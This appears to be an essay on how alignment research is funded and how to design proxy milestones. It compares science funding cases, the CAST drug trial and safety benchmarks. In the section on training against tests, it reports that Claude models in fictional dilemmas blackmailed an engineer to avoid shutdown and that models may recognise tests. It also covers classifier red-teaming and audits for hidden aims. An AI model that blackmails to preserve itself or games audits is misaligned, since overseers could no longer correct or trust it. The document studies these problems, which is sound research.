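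*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison between the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project. Hughes usually appointed a scientist for five years, let them change direction, and gave them two more years of funding if it decided not to renew. Its first review was also lenient. Hughes ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second, and a scientist's recent output predicted the decision only at the second. These terms are close to the ones Manso recommends in his theory.

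The study followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995. A random group of biologists would have made a poor comparison, because Hughes picks people who are already very successful. The researchers instead used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere to keep their laboratories running. From each scientist's record, including important papers from their own laboratory, NIH funding, career stage and field, they estimated the chance that Hughes would appoint someone like that. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators. Then they compared how each group's output changed over time. By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of:

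- papers by 39%
- papers in the most cited 5% of their year by 55%
- papers in the most cited 1% by 97%

Hughes investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it doesn't compare each scientist's rate before and after. The increase makes it harder to argue that Hughes simply picked the best people and took credit for their work, since better scientists with unchanged habits should have had fewer failures.

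The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder comparing them in year 3 would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing.

Hughes did not make its appointments at random, however, so its judges may have spotted people who were about to take more risks anyway. Hughes also gave its scientists more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists, and that the detailed feedback Hughes provides takes up a lot of expert time. One of these researchers also devised the theory that the study supports, so a test by someone else would be valuable.

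Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from a field with plenty of results. Hughes investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and reviewers asked to see only the best five. Hughes could ignore its investigators' failures because they also had successes, whereas a committee reviewing a gravitational-wave detector in 1995 had no successes to look at.

### Comparing the seven cases

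The table summarises how each field in the earlier sections has kept going.

| Field | Patron | Patron's own reason | By-products | Measure of progress | Outside verification | Worst broken promise or false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Governments, a nuclear weapons agency, investors | Energy, weapons upkeep, profit | Weapons data, magnets | Triple product, *Q* | British laser test of a Soviet machine | A demonstration plant by about 2000 |
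| Gravitational waves | US National Science Foundation | Physics that nobody else was funding | Limits on how common events are | Detector noise and range | Other groups' failure to repeat Weber's result | Weber's detections |
| Connectomics | Medical Research Council, a US intelligence agency | Biology, better machine learning | Tracing software, partial maps | Neurons traced, cost per neuron | Experiments on living flies | An "uploaded" fly |
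| Cryptography | National Science Foundation, later companies | Basic research, then online trade | Few, but the work was cheap | Security proofs, factoring records | Attacks by rivals | A cipher meant to last "millions of years" fell in 17 |
| Theoretical alignment | Philanthropists, a British agency | Reducing the danger from advanced AI | More secure software | None until ARC's comparison with sampling | ARC's public contest | Research directions that MIRI gave up |
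| Mechanistic interpretability | AI companies | Safer models, tools to sell | Monitors and audits | Reconstruction scores, practical tasks | Little beyond companies' own tests | A complete explanation of a model |
| Scalable oversight | AI companies | Control over their own future models | Audits of current models | Gap recovered | METR's reviews of risk reports | 20% of OpenAI's computing power |

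Many of these patrons could get something useful well before the final payoff. American weapons scientists used data from fusion shots that never ignited, and AI companies use interpretability tools on models they already sell. The researchers had to accept work that suited the patron, but they didn't have to justify each year's work by its progress toward the final payoff.

LIGO is the main exception, since the National Science Foundation had no other use for a detector. But the project had a champion at the foundation, Rich Isaacson, and graphs that clearly showed the noise falling. So a field can survive without valuable by-products, at least if it has a good measure of progress and a determined official supporting it.

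Each field has also survived at least one broken promise or false claim, though Weber lost his funding and the Superalignment team no longer exists. In the rows on fusion and scalable oversight, the programs lacked money or computing power from their own patrons. A program can therefore miss deadlines as much because of its funder as because of its science.

The older fields had an advantage in outside verification because the people checking the work were often competitors with their own equipment. METR's reviewers, by contrast, depend on Anthropic for much of their evidence about Anthropic's models.

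All seven fields still exist, which limits what a comparison can show. Abandoned fields leave fewer histories and no Nobel lectures. They may have had patient patrons and good graphs just as often, in which case neither helped. The three alignment fields are also too young to count as survivors. MIRI's agenda is the closest to a failure in the table. It had a patron and some good theorems but no way to measure how much work remained. One example can't establish that the lack of such a measure was the cause.

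### Promises that become obligations

Sociologists who study expectations in science argue that a promise attracts money and recruits, and persuades other people to plan around it. Those people then treat the promised result as a requirement. Researchers who say in a grant application that they could build something in ten years are expected to do so once they have the grant. If they miss the date they lose credibility, and so may colleagues who never made the promise, as Weiss found after Weber's claims failed.

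Researchers can't avoid this by promising nothing, because funders tend to pick the proposal that offers more. LIGO's proposal avoided the problem by stating that the first detectors might find nothing, whereas the National Ignition Facility's managers committed to a date and missed it.

Resolution, a new alignment organisation, has made a promise like LIGO's. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the money will either speed up progress towards well-founded confidence in alignment or turn up evidence of why alignment is hard. Resolution could therefore keep its promise even if its research fails, as long as the failure is informative. Outsiders will need a way to tell a real obstacle from slow work, and a proof that a method can't work would be much more convincing than a report that nobody got it to work.

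The grant also has more ordinary conditions. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It wants to raise more from other funders once it has shown that AI systems can do part of the research. Hiring and computing needs are easier to check than progress on alignment, but an organisation can hire quickly and buy a lot of computing power without learning anything.

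### Focused research organizations

University grants suit work that a few people can finish and publish. Most people in a university laboratory are students and postdocs, who need papers in their own names and leave after a few years, so it is hard for them to spend three years making a microscope more reliable. A focused research organization, such as the brain-mapping non-profit E11 Bio, employs scientists and engineers full-time to build one tool or dataset that many laboratories could use. It usually runs for a fixed number of years, and it can keep a team together and judge its members by whether the tool works.

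Such an organisation avoids the restrictions that come with ordinary grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants to a British alignment fund, rules out spending on staff training or on equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. One applicant pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone. These rules suit short projects by existing teams, but nobody could build a new laboratory with such a grant.

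Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered general support to focused research organizations and other non-profit institutes working on AI safety. It also offered to fund the creation of new ones, but warned that these would face more scrutiny than other applicants.

The model works best when people already know what they want to build. A cheaper way to trace neurons is a clear target, whereas MIRI's researchers were still trying to work out which concepts they lacked. Resolution follows only part of the model. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, including engineers, but to spread them over several lines of theory and experiment, any of which could fail. Its founders argue that separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligent AI arrives in three years, they will have time for about six exchanges.

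### Who pays for alignment research in 2026

Alignment researchers have far more money than they did two years ago, and most of it comes from philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports these commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, a category broader than alignment:

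- 2024: $168 million
- 2025: $351 million
- 2026: on track for more than $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what ten other funders gave or will give. Its estimates for this year include about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice. Taken at face value, the figures put Coefficient Giving's share of the 2026 total at about 56%. Researchers it turns down can apply to other funders, but none of a similar size.

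Coefficient Giving also makes grants faster than it used to. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. An unusual proposal has a better chance when it doesn't have to satisfy a whole committee, but there are also fewer people who could notice a bad one.

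Government money comes with stricter terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with support from other governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the first round received more than 800 applications, and 60 of them, or about 7%, were chosen to share £27 million. In the same announcement, UK AISI promised another round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely this year. Some of the fund's former organisers co-founded Resolution.

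AI companies spend much more on their own safety teams than on outside researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service, which are useful for experiments but can't cover salaries.

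All these funders plan in months or a few years:

| Funding | Length |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, when AISI pays directly | 4–6 months recommended |
| Alignment Project in general | 6–24 months recommended |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, single projects | 6–24 months |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory | 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | 3 years |

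The Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, and all these grants would have run out by then. Funders can renew them, as Coefficient Giving did for Epoch AI, but a researcher who must reapply in two years can't count on renewal.

Funders have serious reasons for the short terms. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, in which case a ten-year program would finish too late to help. AI systems may also let researchers do ten years of work in much less time. Both arguments are reasonable, but researchers with two years of money will still tend to choose problems on which they can show something in 18 months.

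The money could also disappear while it is still needed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next large increase in funding depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. In November, Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted put the risk at 10% or more. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash would hurt several funders at once. Another person suggested this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI stalled. That would be true of a lasting slowdown, but share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps improving.

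### Careers that depend on visible output

A grant's terms also determine what a researcher has to produce. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants to list the five most relevant things they and their collaborators have produced, and to propose research with "clear, tangible outputs". The fund pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. If they can't finish and don't have a good reason, the fund may ask for some of the money back.

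These conditions are nearly the opposite of Manso's, which protect people from the consequences of an early failure. AISI accepts theoretical work and says it has no preference between immediate and long-term benefits. It also has to account for the public money it spends. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge the same constraint on the NIH, which needs decisions it can defend to Congress. But a theorist who spends a year finding out that an idea doesn't work will struggle to describe that year as a series of milestones.

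Private funders can be more flexible, though they also look for a record of success. In 2025 Open Philanthropy set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and advised people with several interests to apply for something else. A year later, under its new name, it made its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been AISI's chief scientist and helped develop the main method that companies use to align their models. Someone with his record can raise money for a plan that may well fail, which a new graduate with the same plan probably couldn't do.

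Experienced people are now scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them. Resolution plans to hire researchers who don't need much mentoring, and its founders admit this could leave fewer openings for beginners. They would like someone to create the equivalent of postdoctoral posts, where younger researchers could pursue their own ideas. Those posts would have to last well beyond two years to give beginners the kind of protection Hughes gave established biologists.

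## How to choose proxy milestones

Britain's Alignment Project pays researchers after they report on their milestones, so it matters whether a doomed project could reach the same milestones. Reaching a milestone is evidence about whether a program is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often sound programs reach it compared with unsound ones.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a funder gives an alignment agenda a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that it would eventually work. A sound agenda would pass a certain milestone 80% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such agendas, 80 of the 100 sound ones would pass, along with 540 of the 900 unsound ones. After a pass, the chance that the agenda is sound is therefore

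80 ÷ (80 + 540) ≈ 13%

If unsound agendas passed only 20% of the time, 180 of them would get through, and a pass would raise the chance that an agenda is sound to 80 ÷ (80 + 180), or about 31%. Sound agendas pass at the same rate in both cases. People who design a milestone should therefore spend at least as much time on how a bad program might pass it as on how a good one would.

Failing a milestone is also informative, but by different amounts:

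| Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

The third row describes a basic check that almost any sound program would pass, so passing it means little, but a program that fails should probably close. The last row describes a breakthrough. A team that achieves one deserves much more money. A team that falls short loses hardly any credibility, and cutting its grant for that reason would be a mistake.

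Passing several easy milestones can count as much as passing a hard one, but it would take about five independent passes of the milestone in the first row to equal one pass of the milestone in the second.

Nobody knows exactly how many unsound agendas would pass a given test. Researchers can sometimes get a rough idea by trying the test on something they know is wrong. Biologists did this when they connected a worm's neural wiring to a virtual fly, and the fly still walked.

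### The heart drugs that passed

Medical researchers often use proxies because waiting to see which patients die takes years. They call these *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for strokes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper.

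In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many irregular heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed those beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives. The cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions for them. Many thought it would be unethical to run a trial in which some patients didn't get the drugs.

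The trial the doubters wanted went ahead anyway. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987, after a pilot study with 500 people. The US government's heart institute, NHLBI, describes the trial's two stages on its page *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients with at least six irregular beats an hour first took one of three drugs to see whether it reduced those beats. Only patients whose irregular beats fell by 80% or more, and who had therefore passed the proxy milestone, went on to the second stage, in which researchers randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo.

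By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the first stage and 1,727 of them, or 75%, had reached the second. *Preliminary report* (1989), published that August, reported that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, but had to stop early again because it also raised deaths.

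A doctor who checked only patients' heartbeats would have concluded that the drugs worked in three out of four. The irregular beats were a real warning sign, but suppressing them didn't eliminate the danger, and the drugs caused harm in another way that the investigators couldn't explain.

Doctors may then have applied the trial's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the results to people with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST hadn't studied. A failed test, like a successful one, is mainly evidence about cases similar to those tested.

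### When a surrogate is good enough

A few months before the CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). He argued that a surrogate must "capture" the whole relationship between a treatment and the outcome that matters. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions that researchers use to check this. In plain words:

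1. The treatment improves the final outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. Patients who do better on the surrogate also tend to have better outcomes.
4. Once researchers take the surrogate into account, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

Doctors in the 1980s had good evidence for the second and third conditions and assumed the first. The fourth is the hardest to meet because it requires that the treatment not help or harm patients in any way that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The CAST drugs improved the surrogate but increased deaths, so they must have harmed patients in a way it didn't reflect.

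The fourth condition is also easy to meet by accident, because a study with too few patients may fail to detect a further difference.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that a surrogate often predicts which patients will do well but less often predicts which treatment will do better. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but a drug that shrinks more tumours may not extend anyone's life. To learn whether a surrogate predicts which treatment will do better, researchers need many trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. Doctors have such evidence for blood pressure and cholesterol, since many drugs that lower them also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths.

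Alignment researchers can't check the first condition for systems much more capable than people, because nobody has built one. They can still use the fourth condition as a warning and look for ways to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, such as making the model more capable in general or training it on the test.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the first possibility in *Safetywashing*. For each of 26 chatbots, they combined scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as maths and reasoning, into one capability score. They then compared the chatbots' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that two rankings were identical.

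| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by a user | −31% |
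| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The general capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as those tests did. About half of all the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company that did no safety research and trained a larger model would probably have scored higher on those benchmarks, so a higher score was very weak evidence that any safety technique worked.

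The last row is the most useful for a researcher. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so a company whose new model was more capable but less sycophantic had probably done something to reduce the sycophancy.

A small choice in a benchmark's formula can decide whether it measures safety or capability. Suppose one model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives 95% confidence in its answers, while another answers 60% correctly and always gives 60% confidence. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model appears about five times as good only because it answers more questions correctly. Among real language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between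 accuracy and good Brier scores, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and good scores on a measure that counted only errors in confidence.

These numbers come from models that are now very old, and some would be different today. A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have one too. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing techniques on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that people would keep doing this once a benchmark became popular, because of the pressure to raise the score by any means. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

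### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also spoil a good test by training on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which a model can get its way by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did something wrong in 22% of them.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave, which reduced its rate of misbehavior to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. By this measure, the model had become about twenty times safer. But the training hadn't reduced misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situations.

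They then tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these produced the same improvement on the original test with about 1/28 as much material, and the model also did better on an audit. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a model trained on blackmail stories can pass a test about blackmail whether or not it would behave well elsewhere. A model trained on something quite different is less likely to pass unless it has learned something more general.

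Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had this training. Sonnet 4.5's excellent scores may therefore have come partly from practice, as well as from its ability to recognise tests.

The training left the model's behaviour elsewhere roughly unchanged, whereas the CAST drugs harmed patients. But the training also removed a warning sign, which is why Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky. Their own audits could become less useful as a warning sign if developers keep using them to choose between training methods. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

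### Anthropic's public goals

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing dated goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls them a "forcing function" to make departments work together, and the company logs every change. Its *Previous goals* preserves the old versions, most of which state how confident the company was of success. Outsiders can therefore compare what Anthropic promised with what it did, except where the company has redacted details to protect its technology or avoid helping attackers.

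GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the goals are non-binding and that Anthropic introduced them in the same policy that dropped its commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions but decides for itself what counts as a good argument. The policy's main architect wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". This is a reasonable defence of looser goals, because people who must meet a binding target may put compliance ahead of safety, but looser goals are also easier to abandon.

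By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had archived five goals and counted four of them as complete. Parts of these goals were easy, such as writing an internal report on data retention and choosing two security projects. A company can do such tasks on schedule even if its safety program is unsound, so finishing them was evidence of little more than good organisation.

The goal on *red-teaming* (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) was much harder. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people getting help with biological and chemical weapons, and pays outsiders who find ways past them. It set itself the goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined by January 2027, and had "moderate confidence" that it could. In October it announced success. It had tested its automated system on eight questions from the outsiders' contests, against three generations of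 classifier. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the contests had taken weeks or months.

This was a good milestone because Anthropic could have failed and the humans it had to beat were trying to win money. The result is also unlikely to be luck. If the system and the best human had been evenly matched, the system would have had a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all eight questions, even if the three classifiers always gave the same result. The milestone is also directly linked to safety, since Anthropic can fix the weaknesses it finds.

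The main doubts concern how much the comparison covered and who judged it. The goal also included chemical weapons, but the comparison used only classifiers for biological ones. Anthropic wanted the method partly to stay ahead of attackers working for governments, and beating contestants is only modest evidence that the method can do that. Anthropic also wrote the standard ("more substantial in aggregate"), ran the comparison and judged the result a pass. Until it publishes the further detail it has planned, outsiders can't check, for example, whether the system's builders had seen the winning human attempts.

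The fifth goal concerned alignment, and Anthropic retired it 18 days after its target date. The company had planned to check its training data for conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and to test its alignment assessments thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models. It had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. Interpretability became an important part of the assessments, but the tests on misaligned models were less extensive than planned. One goal is too little evidence to judge Anthropic's forecasting, and "moderate confidence" can't be scored the way "70%" can.

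The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The data may have been clean, or the check may have been too weak to find the remaining problems. Anthropic could have told the difference by hiding some bad examples in the data, but its update doesn't mention doing so.

Anthropic says it is still considering which goals work best for alignment, and the October Roadmap has no dated alignment goal. Yet in the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to be auditing alignment systematically by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could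 keep up. To end the pause for that reason, Anthropic will need some way to tell that those measures have kept up.

### Five rules for a milestone

The cases suggest five rules:

1. Have a theory that connects the milestone to the goal. Fusion physicists can calculate what triple product a reactor needs at a given temperature, whereas heart doctors had a correlation and a plausible story.
2. Choose a result that an unsound program would probably fail to produce. The Alignment Research Center's contest was a real test because other people's sampling methods could beat the center's own approach, and in the first round they did. DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses its proxy tasks in a similar spirit.
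3. Let someone else check, preferably a rival. Western physicists believed the Soviet fusion result after a British team measured it with a British laser.
4. Plant known cases, as LIGO did with its fake signal, and include some blanks to reveal false alarms.
5. Say in advance when the measure expires. A benchmark for misbehaviour expires when developers train on cases like it, and the triple product stops tracking progress in laser fusion once the fuel ignites.

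The last rule is the easiest to agree to and then ignore. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs for serious conditions on the basis of surrogates, on the condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Some of those approvals were recent, but companies also have little reason to hurry once they are selling a drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* recommends that the agency require the trial to be under way before approval and require annual public reports on the trial's status. A research funder could similarly ask a team to start work on its next measure before relying on the current one.

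### A test for auditors

These rules can improve the auditing of AI models for hidden aims. A stronger milestone than the earlier auditing games might work like this:

1. An outside group prepares 20 versions of a model. It plants an unwanted aim in ten of them and gives the other ten equally unusual but harmless training.
2. The auditors don't know how many versions have a planted aim, and they can't search the training data.
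3. They pass if they identify at least eight of the ten altered models and wrongly accuse no more than one of the others.

The test distinguishes well between methods that find planted aims and methods that don't. Auditors who tossed a coin for each model would pass about once in 1,700 attempts, while auditors whose method catches 90% of planted aims and wrongly accuses 5% of harmless models would pass about 85% of the time.

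But the agenda's goal is to find aims that arise by accident in more capable models, and no theory connects passing this test to achieving that goal. Perhaps 60% of the methods that will eventually fail on those models would pass this test today. If so, and if 80% of the methods that will eventually work would also pass, a pass would raise a funder's confidence from 10% to only 13%. To raise it to 31%, the organisers would have to make the test harder for the methods that will eventually fail. They could use models that picked up bad aims from flawed rewards instead of planting the aims directly. They could also train the altered models on descriptions of how auditors work, or use auditors who are much less capable than the model.

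The milestone should also lapse if developers start training models to pass the audit, or if models learn to recognise the audit and change their behaviour. Developers might not notice that models have learned to do this, so it would be safer for the result to lapse automatically with each new generation of models.

### Where no good proxy may exist

No test of a weak model can show directly what a much more capable one would do with a real chance to escape its overseers' control. Anthropic's August risk report warns that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the next model could be dangerous even if every earlier model passed every audit. Doctors followed patients until some had strokes, and so learned that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, but it would be too dangerous for alignment researchers to learn from a series of catastrophes.

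Developers could build a limited record by publishing, before each release, what their audits predict about the model's behaviour in real use. Outsiders would later compare the predictions with what happened. The 2026 security incidents are a rough example, because Anthropic partly blamed them on faults it had already found in its models. Over several generations, such a record could show whether audits predict the behaviour of slightly more capable models, though it would help little if models changed suddenly.

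Some alignment questions lack a proxy because people don't agree on what success would be. Researchers can measure whether a model follows a written constitution, but not whether the constitution contains the right principles.

A funder who can't find a good milestone for an agenda should admit it and leave the estimate at 10%. That may still justify a grant, since a small chance of solving an important problem can be worth a lot of money. A poor milestone would make the decision feel better founded, but the researchers would then spend part of the grant on meeting it.
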